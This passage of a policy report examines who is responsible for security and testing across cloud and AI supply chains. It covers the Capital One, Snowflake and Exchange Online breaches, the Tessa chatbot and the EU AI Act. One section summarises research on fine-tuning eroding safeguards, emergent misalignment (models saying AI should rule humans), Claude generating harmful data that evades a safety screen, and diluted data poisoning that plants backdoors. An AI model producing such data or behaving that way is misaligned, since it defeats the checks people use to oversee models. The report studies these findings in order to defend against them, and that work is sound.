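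Under Amazon's division of responsibility, the customer was responsible for both the faulty configuration and the wide permissions. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) said the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traces the failure in risk assessment to about 2015. It also criticises the bank's network controls, its handling of alerts, an internal audit that missed numerous weaknesses, and a board that did not hold managers to account for some of the weaknesses the audit did find. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

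The OCC did not mention Amazon in the order. The case was about how a bank had managed its own risks, so the omission doesn't show whether Amazon could have done more.

Amazon's view was that the customer had made the mistakes. Stephen Schmidt, then the chief information security officer of AWS, explained this in an August 2019 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which Duo's *AWS Promises to Scan for Misconfigured Servers* quotes at length. He blamed the configuration of a firewall that Capital One had installed and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He wrote that request forgery was "not the primary factor" because it was one of several ways the intruder could have reached the data once past the firewall. Amazon had published guidance on all of this, and a customer that gave each program only the permissions it needed would have lost relatively little even with a faulty firewall.

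Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, they argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and so shared responsibility for the theft. Their best evidence was that, by their account, Google had built in mandatory protection against such requests in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. They also said security experts had been publicly discussing Amazon's lack of it for five years. An Amazon spokesperson told The Hill, in *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, that the intruder could have used other methods with the access already gained. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment on whether it would investigate.

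In November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes how it works. A program must first send a type of web request called PUT to get a secret token, which it must include in every later request. Firewalls seldom pass on PUT requests from outside. After studying other companies' firewalls and how customers misconfigure them, Amazon expected the new step to block this route "in the vast majority of cases". As an extra precaution, the reply containing the token expires as soon as it leaves the machine.

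By Amazon's own analysis, a change in its design would probably have blocked the intruder's route, though perhaps not every alternative. Capital One could also have prevented the theft with little effort, by correcting one firewall or narrowing one set of permissions. But it first had to discover the mistake, and every other customer with a similar firewall had to do the same separately. Amazon could protect nearly all of them with one engineering change.

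It did not make them use it. The same announcement called the old version "fully secure" and left both versions switched on, so an intruder could keep using the old one unless the customer disabled it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) gives the timetable for changing that:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The new version becomes available, with the old one still on |
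| March 2023 | A new edition of Amazon's own operating system uses the new version by default |
| November 2023 | Machines started from the console's quick-start menu accept only the new version |
| Mid-2024 (planned) | Newly released types of machine accept only the new version, unless the customer turns the old one on |

The plan therefore made the safer design the default for new types of machine more than four years after the design was introduced. It did not switch off the old version on machines customers were already running.

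### Snowflake and the optional second factor

Companies use Snowflake's service to store and analyse large amounts of data. In the spring of 2024, criminals logged in to many customers' accounts, including those of Ticketmaster and AT&T, copied the data and demanded money.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated and found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The criminals logged in to customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from computers used by the customers' employees and contractors, in some cases as early as 2020. The passwords still worked, the accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, and the customers had not restricted which network addresses people could log in from. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected.

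Customers are responsible for controlling access at every level of the cloud model, so responsibility for the Snowflake thefts was formally even clearer than at Capital One. The customers had let old passwords stay valid and had not turned on a protection that Snowflake offered. Each could have prevented the theft of its own data with little effort.

Snowflake, however, ran the login page that all of these customers used. It could have required a second factor there, which would have made a password stolen in 2020 of little use on its own. It was also better placed to notice the attack. A customer that sees one login from an unfamiliar address may assume an employee is travelling, whereas the provider can see similar logins at dozens of companies. But some users find a second factor a nuisance, and automated programs that log in with a password can't enter a code from a phone, so customers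 need time to move them to another method.

Snowflake responded in July 2024 by giving administrators an option to require a second factor from all their users. In October it made a second factor the default for people logging in to new accounts. That default didn't cover existing accounts, including the ones the criminals had robbed, so Snowflake also announced that it would gradually phase out password-only logins.

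### Exchange Online and the logs that cost extra

In the third case, the fault was the provider's, and a customer found it. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

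The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email service accepts if it carries a valid signature. Anyone with the key could sign their own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It did not set up an alert for keys that had grown too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked signatures meant it also opened company and government accounts.

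No customer could have fixed any of this. A customer with strong passwords, a second login factor and perfect settings was just as exposed, because the intruders never had to log in. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found that other large cloud providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, recorded each token it issued in a database where possible, which makes it possible to reject a forged one.

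The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security team noticed odd access to its email systems, and the next day an alarm the team had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm used a log of mailbox access, called MailItemsAccessed, to flag any departure from the usual pattern of which applications opened the department's mail. The activity could have been innocent, and the alarm had been wrong before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

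The State Department had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, a more expensive government subscription that included extra logging. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later reproduced the intruders' method of extracting email and judged that it must have left traces in MailItemsAccessed. The evidence would therefore have existed for every victim if Microsoft had recorded it for all customers.

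The Commerce Department did not have a licence for Microsoft's premium logging when intruders got into its email, so Microsoft had not collected the premium logs for that period. Microsoft told the department about the intrusion on 23 June and at first dated the access to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later put the first access at 6 June. Microsoft switched on premium logging for the department, but the new logs covered only what happened from then on. Victims in the UK also lacked the enhanced logs, so the country's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

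Free logs alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because it produces so much data, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's rules drew on three years' experience with suspicious access to mailboxes. But one capable customer was able to expose the attack on all the others, so giving more customers the log would have increased the chances of an early warning. It would also have helped the other customers establish afterwards what they had lost.

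Customers also depended on Microsoft to explain the intrusion. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the intruders had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, customers were relying on a mistaken account when deciding how far to trust the service. Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key when the board finished its review.

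In July 2023 Microsoft announced that customers on its standard plan would get more of the premium logs at no extra charge. It said the change would cover detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, with storage for 180 days instead of 90. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect who had found that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed, the record of email access and the most important part of the change, until September 2024.

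US federal agencies got the logs earlier, in February 2024, whatever licence they had. CISA said that Microsoft would switch them on automatically, in line with the agency's principle that technology companies should supply good audit logs without extra charge or configuration. But in its guidance on the expanded logs, Microsoft said that customers still had to enable two records of what people search for in email and documents, which it called "critical" for detecting intruders.

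The board wanted the whole industry to stop selling security logs as an extra. It recommended a minimum standard requiring providers to log any access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff, and to let the customer see those logs free of charge for at least six months. Whether logs should be included or sold separately is also a question when an integrator or a hospital needs the usage logs of an AI model.

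### Do customers really control their settings?

Cloud providers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't be blamed for failing to prevent such breaches, because customers control their own settings and know things about their business that the provider doesn't. A storage area open to the whole internet is a serious problem if it holds medical records but normal if it holds pictures for a public website. After the Capital One theft, Amazon promised to scan for risky configurations, but it could only offer to warn customers because it couldn't tell from outside whether a setting was a mistake. If providers changed a setting overnight, some customers' older software would also stop working.

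The reply holds only if customers had the relevant control. Exchange Online customers had no control over the signing key. They could have bought the better logs, but it is odd to treat an expensive subscription as the customer's safeguard against the provider's mistakes. Capital One controlled its firewall and permissions, and it could have used local firewall rules to restrict access to the metadata service, but it could not choose the safer version of the service, which did not yet exist. Of the customers in the three cases, Snowflake's had the most control, since their users could have enrolled in two-factor authentication.

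Customers who leave a setting unchanged have not necessarily decided to keep it. Amazon's metadata service offers an unusually good test of this, because the safer version was free, well documented and available for years before it became a default. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the cloud setups of thousands of customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, in September 2024. Nearly five years after the safer version was released, only 32% of the rented Amazon machines refused the old one. Customers might have had good reasons for keeping the old version, but 70% of the machines had used only the safer one in the previous two weeks.

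Those machines could have refused the old version without disruption. Subtracting the 32% that already did leaves at least 38% of all machines on which the customer was accepting a risk for no benefit, most likely because nobody had looked at the setting. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the two-week window could miss a program that runs once a month.

Defaults seem to make a large difference. Of the machines that customers had started in the two weeks before Datadog collected its data, 42% refused the old version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Amazon had changed several defaults in between, but awareness of the problem had also grown, so the defaults don't explain the whole difference. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that about half of the machines refused the old version by the following year, though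 older ones were still less likely to. Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce a comparable protection by default, so their customers don't have to find the setting.

The results for storage are more mixed. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new storage areas by default. The share of storage areas covered by such a block rose from 73% to 79% between Datadog's 2023 and 2024 studies, but the share that anyone on the internet could read barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. In Microsoft's cloud, which introduced a similar default in November 2023, the public share fell from 5% to 2.6%. Customers probably keep some of the remaining storage public on purpose. The rest may predate the new defaults, which don't apply to existing storage areas. To protect those, a provider has to either change settings its customers are using, which risks breaking things, or persuade customers one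 at a time.

Customers tend to keep convenient but risky defaults. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined how companies connect to AI models that run in the cloud. Microsoft's service automatically creates long-lived access keys, and a thief who steals one can use it until someone cancels it. Among organisations using Microsoft's cloud, 97% kept this default. On Amazon's equivalent service, only 17% of organisations used long-lived keys. The Microsoft figure may include organisations that never use their keys, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but an unused key can still leak.

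All these figures come from Datadog's customers, and the company benefits when people worry about their settings. But organisations that pay for monitoring are probably more careful than average, so others may neglect their settings more.

A provider is particularly unconvincing when it blames customers for using default settings that it chose. Senator Ron Wyden made this complaint about Microsoft in a letter after the Exchange Online intrusion. According to *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, from his office, Microsoft had responded to SolarWinds, an earlier hacking campaign against federal agencies, partly by blaming customers for using the default logging settings it had chosen.

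Customers can still change a safe default. A company that needs the old metadata service can turn it on, and one that wants a public website can open its storage. The default protects the many customers who never look at the setting, and only those with an unusual need have to change it. Providers should therefore choose the safe value wherever nearly all customers need the same one, as with a second login factor or a basic security log. The right permissions, however, vary by customer. Amazon can't know which files a bank's program needs to read, so it can provide tools and warnings, but the bank has to make the decision and is accountable for it.

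AI products also have some settings that can be the same for every customer and others that should vary. A model developer could reasonably notify every customer before replacing a model version, because hardly anyone benefits from an unannounced change. But how readily a model should leave out detail depends on its use. A setting that produces a suitably brief summary of a sales meeting could lead the model to omit the only mention of a patient's allergy at hospital D. Company A can't choose the right value for both without knowing what its customers are building.

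## Who tests the model after someone changes it

Even if each company in the hospital example tests its own work carefully, hospital D could still end up with a product that nobody has tested. A test result applies only to one version of a model, with particular instructions and tools, used by particular people. Every company down the chain changes at least one of these, and model developer A can change the model again after D's doctors start relying on it.

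### What each change does to the earlier tests

Suppose A asked its model several thousand dangerous questions before release and counted how often it answered them. Fine-tuner B then trains the model on medical text and sells the new version, so A's figures come from different weights than the ones the hospital runs. They are still a reasonable first guess at how B's version behaves, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot, and B needs to test the model again to know whether it has.

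Integrator C doesn't change the weights, so B's results still hold for the model on its own. But B tested it with medical exam questions, each a single, well-organized paragraph. C instructs the model to write half a page and gives it access to the patient's file, which contains forty pages of notes, including letters from other hospitals. If C later lets the model write to the file, a diagnosis it invents can become part of the patient's record.

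Hospital D changes who uses the summariser. C may have tried it with doctors who knew their patients, while D gives it to agency staff who have never met the patients and can't tell when something is missing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar problem in recruitment. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it for all its vacancies or lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Either change may alter the risk to applicants, even though the code and training data stay the same.

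Finally, A can put everyone's tests out of date at once by replacing the model. B has to repeat its fine-tuning, because its changes apply only to the old weights. C may be able to stay on the old version until A or the cloud host retires it.

### How harmless training data can weaken safeguards

Model developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether that training survives fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had a stronger model, GPT-4, score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

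After the models were trained on one such collection, Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The researchers suggest that the new training may partly undo the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse.

Both models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would weaken a current model's safeguards. But the finding that a company can do this damage by accident still holds. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) treats this as a problem for regulation, since a fine-tuner that has unknowingly weakened a model's safeguards has no reason to look for the damage.

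Later work found that narrow training can affect behaviour on quite different subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave malicious advice, for example, or said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%.

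In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on these examples showed almost no misalignment, so models seem to learn from the apparent intention behind the code.

B has no plans to train on insecure code, but its medical data could easily contain bad advice. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on narrow datasets of bad advice, one of them medical, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Those datasets contained only bad advice, so a few errors in a large medical collection would probably do much less. But a fine-tuner that tests only medical knowledge would miss this kind of change.

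B could try to prevent the problem by screening its data, but screening has limits. In a stress test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic researchers told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Because the researchers asked for harmful data and allowed many attempts, the result doesn't show how often such data turns up by chance. But since harmful data can pass a screen, a clean screening report can't replace a test of the finished model.

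Checking each batch of data separately has a similar weakness. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that tampered data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The experiments used small models. If larger ones behave the same way, two companies in a chain could each check and approve their own batch, and the combined data could still create a backdoor.

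B can detect much of this by running the same tests before and after fine-tuning. Without that comparison, nobody in the chain knows whether A's safety training still works. B is the only company sure to have both versions, and a few hundred questions like those of Qi and colleagues cost little to run. The questions should cover dangerous requests and general conduct as well as medicine. B may have to write its own if A keeps its safety tests secret, and the comparison won't reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

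### Faults that arise between components

Even if B and C retest their own parts, the parts may fail when combined. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a cascade: each component changes what the next one receives until the effects add up to something nobody intended. They surveyed published audits of language models and found two main kinds. The first examines the model itself, or varies one component, such as a system prompt, while leaving the rest alone. The second examines a finished application from outside and judges its results. Neither kind traces how one component affects another.

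Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights. Another company's service processes all of this and classifies it as a crisis. Because of that result, an open-weight model receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply. The employee now has a formal report on file over a moment of stress. A test of the language model would show that it followed its plan, and the classifier's result is at least defensible given the messages it received.

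The hospital's summariser could fail in the same way. C's software might cut long files to the most recent thirty pages to fit them into the model. B's model might have learned to leave out whatever doctors rarely ask about. C's screen might have room for only five items. Each part could pass its own test, and the summary could still omit a penicillin allergy recorded once in 2009.

D could catch that by comparing summaries with complete notes, and Neumann and Singh accept that tests of finished applications pick up some cascades. But D would not know whether to complain to B or C, and each could reply that its part works as described. A few hundred ordinary test cases may also never reach a component that runs only when another one raises an alarm. AI agents make testing harder because they choose their own tools while they work and can assemble a different chain for each task.

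Open weights don't solve the problem either, since the software around an open model can remain secret. The paper is an argument based on a literature survey, not an experiment, so it can't show how common such faults are. It proposes directions for research, such as tracing data from one component to the next, but no finished testing method.

In Schnurr's example, a large hospital uses four systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward. The fourth uses the ward system's estimates to help allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the ward alarm's vendor had validated the alarm against the old scores. If patients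 whom the old version rated high-risk now get lower scores, the alarm will sound later, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

In this hypothetical example, the first vendor is hard to fault, because it tested its update and found a real improvement. It may not know that the alarm uses its scores. Only the hospital can know that the two systems are connected, so it has to tell the vendors. It also needs notice of the update early enough to retest the alarm.

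### Tessa, the chatbot that started giving diet advice

In 2023 a change of this kind reached people at risk of eating disorders. Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Academic researchers, including Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and C. Barr Taylor, had designed it to help prevent eating disorders. It used rules to choose from replies that experts had written. The researchers had tested an early version in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk. Worries about weight and body shape fell more among women who used the chatbot than among those who did not. A company called Cass operated the software. In this report's terms, the researchers were the developers, Cass the integrator and NEDA the deployer.

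In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its responses, which recommended counting calories and losing weight. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

The charity and the company described the cause differently to NPR, the US public radio network, in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. He said NEDA's contract covered the feature. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

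Both accounts could be true. A contract can allow a supplier to improve its product without requiring it to announce each improvement, and an outsider can't tell whether this one did without reading it. Neither side disputed the upgrade itself, which is enough to explain how the testing failed. The trial had tested a version of Tessa that could only say what experts had written. After the upgrade, Tessa could compose new sentences, so the trial was no longer evidence that it was safe. Cass knew about the change, but the researchers and NEDA had the specialist knowledge to recognise dangerous advice at once.

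NEDA could have found the problem by testing its chatbot with difficult questions every month, but it had little reason to suspect that a program with fixed replies would start producing new ones. If Cass had told NEDA about the upgrade, NEDA would have had that reason. A right to refuse the upgrade until its experts had tried it would have let NEDA act on the notice.

### What EU law requires after a change

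The EU's AI Act places most of the duty to assess a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the company that sells it under its own name. In the hospital chain that is C. Article 25 decides what happens when someone else changes the system. The current text, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces with the amendments of July 2026, makes another company the provider in three situations:

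- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If D made a substantial modification to C's summariser, D would therefore take over the provider's duties for its version, including having it assessed. C would stop being the provider of that version but would have to cooperate. Since July the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. This covers much of the evidence that a carmaker gets from a supplier through a development interface agreement.

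But C can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, though Schnurr notes that the law leaves open what form the restriction must take and whether C must also enforce it by technical means. A company that ignores the restriction then has all the provider's duties and no right to C's help, which may be fair to C but does not make the changed system safer.

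The rule also depends on what counts as substantial. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the safety requirements or changes the intended purpose. If C declares in advance that it will replace the underlying model from time to time, and assesses those changes within stated limits, a replacement may not need a new assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore decide strategically how broadly to write the first assessment.

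Schnurr would exempt routine updates from the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their products, but he suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and both would benefit from a light rule on updates, though the periodic checks would limit that benefit. Periodic checks would also suit language models, whose behaviour can drift over a year without any single large change.

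Schnurr found that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. He wrote before the final amendments to Article 25, but these did not add such a requirement. The duty to cooperate is therefore of little use to a provider that doesn't know its system has been modified.

Another paragraph of Article 25 comes closer to the car industry's solution. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any part of it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among those parts. C would need such an agreement with B, and it could require B to provide test results for the fine-tuned version and notice before updates. The parties decide those details themselves, although the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

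Article 53 covers the developers of foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, A must keep two sets of documents up to date. The first is for the authorities, on request, and includes A's testing process and results. The second is for companies that want to build the model into a system, and must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The article mentions evaluation results only for the first set, so C may get a description of the model's weaknesses without the results behind it. A can also withhold trade secrets. B is in a weaker position than C because the second set is for companies that build systems, and B makes only a model.

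*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility spread across many companies. The paper is about agents, but the criticism also applies to the summariser. C can learn from A's documents what A's model was like before B changed it, but someone still has to test the changed model.

Whether these rules would cover the summariser is also uncertain. The summariser would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, but C might describe it as an office tool. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider can't avoid the rules just by being vague, because a system offered for broad use without excluding high-risk uses counts as high-risk.

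The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by then generally fall under the rules only after a significant change in design. If D installs the summariser in 2027, a later redesign could bring it under the Act for the first time.

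### One third of the original training

B might also count as the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. The Act doesn't define when fine-tuning has this effect, so the Commission explained its view in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the European Commission (2025) uses the computing power spent on the modification. If F is the number of operations used for fine-tuning and T the number used to train the original model, the criterion is

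F / T > 1/3

Suppose A used 10²⁵ operations to train its model and B used 10²² to fine-tune it. Then F / T = 10²² / 10²⁵ = 1/1,000. B would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the threshold, more than 300 times what it used.

If B doesn't know T and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. B's 10²² operations are below both thresholds, at about 30% of the lower one.

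The rule can also be expressed in terms of data because, according to the guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so F / T is roughly the ratio of new data to old. To become a provider, B would have to train on about a third as much data as A used to build the model.

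The safety experiments used far less. If each of the 6,000 examples in *Emergent Misalignment* contained 500 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, the set would total three million tokens. Leading models train on trillions. If the original model trained on ten trillion, F / T would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

Improving a model's capabilities after its main training can also be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others, which found that most techniques for doing this raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

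The criterion therefore measures how much compute a fine-tuner used, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. The Commission chose it for practical reasons, since a company can calculate compute before it starts fine-tuning and a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. The Commission also acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that the approach may change. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as an advantage, because most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

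Even above the threshold, B would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. It would have to evaluate the modified model for systemic risk only if A's model was already classified as posing that risk. Below the threshold, B has no duty as a model provider to repeat A's safety tests. If the summariser is high-risk, C has to assess the whole system and can demand B's results in their written agreement. If the summariser is not high-risk, any testing depends on what the companies put in their contracts.

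Under the guidelines, a model that A itself develops further remains the same model, so A must keep its documents current and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess the risks throughout the model's life. When B fine-tunes through A's online service and never holds the weights, it can be unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. That seems sensible, since A, which holds the weights, could run its safety tests on B's version before releasing it to B's customers.

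### When nobody sold the model

A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with the model's developer beyond a standard licence. Many American companies are in this position with Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

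A company that downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model is the only one able to test the result, since the developer may never learn that the modified version exists. This would also be true of an American model, even if it would be easier to trust for those mainly worried about a foreign government.

One advantage of open weights over a rented model is that the file on a company's own servers stays the same until the company replaces it. The developer of a downloaded model therefore can't cause the problem Tessa had, an upgrade that the deployer says it knew nothing about. But repairs don't arrive automatically either, and a developer that finds a dangerous fault has no list of customers to warn.

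Developers can still reduce some risks before they publish. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. It published the model's weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a test of hacking ability from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

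This kind of measure should survive fine-tuning better than a trained refusal, because weakening a refusal exposes knowledge the model already has, while restoring missing knowledge requires new data. But the reduction was modest, and a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking. Moonshot's decision also doesn't address the faults a fine-tuner is more likely to cause, such as a summariser that guesses too often.

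A developer that publishes weights could describe its intended uses and the tests it ran, much as a chip maker does for a safety element out of context. EU law often doesn't require it to. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from both sets of documents, provided the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or, under the guidelines, models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Article 25 excuses suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exception. C therefore seems to need a written agreement with a developer that may never respond.

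C could end up with even more responsibility. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, and C builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, the guidelines treat C as the model's provider. C would then have to document how the model was trained. The rule discourages companies from choosing such models, but a company that chooses one lacks the knowledge to document training it never saw.

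### Should the law regulate fine-tuners directly?

Williams and colleagues examine this question for the EU and the UK. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, whether by changing its weights or by adding software around it, so both B and C would qualify.

Rules that apply directly to B would let a regulator intervene with B instead of waiting for A to act. Well-meaning companies would know what precautions they are expected to take, and simple duties such as registration would let regulators see who is modifying what. If the rules covered only A, it could evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that A itself may not do.

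The main objection to regulating companies that modify models is that there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues report more than 900,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 late that year. A regulator could hardly inspect every company, and the cost of compliance would burden small firms most. Many fine-tuners also lack the access needed to find or fix a fault, especially if they work through a developer's online service.

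Regulating only A has different drawbacks. A could check who its customers are, watch for risky fine-tuning and leave a margin in its safety tests for what others might do to the model. Most of this is impractical once the weights are public. With a closed model, such regulation could lead A to store customers' conversations for long periods, or to forbid all modifications and strengthen its hold on the market.

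The authors recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both sides and requiring model developers to consider likely modifications whenever the law makes them assess risk. They would extend duties to some fine-tuners only if harm from modified models continues. They found few verifiable cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. The shortage of cases is a fair reason to avoid burdensome rules, but cases will remain hard to find as long as nobody compares models before and after fine-tuning.

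If direct rules become necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest applying them only to modified versions of models that the law already regulates. A fine-tuner would come under the rules if it intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer against that modification. It would then have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk.

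This would cover a company that strips out safeguards on purpose. It would probably not cover B, which trained on ordinary medical text, received no warning and knows of no damage. A company could even avoid the rules by not checking for damage. The experiments on harmless data suggest a simpler rule, that anyone who changes the weights of a regulated model and supplies it to others should repeat a short set of safety tests and pass on the results. That would cost far less than a full assessment, and it would give B the knowledge that the paper's second case depends on.

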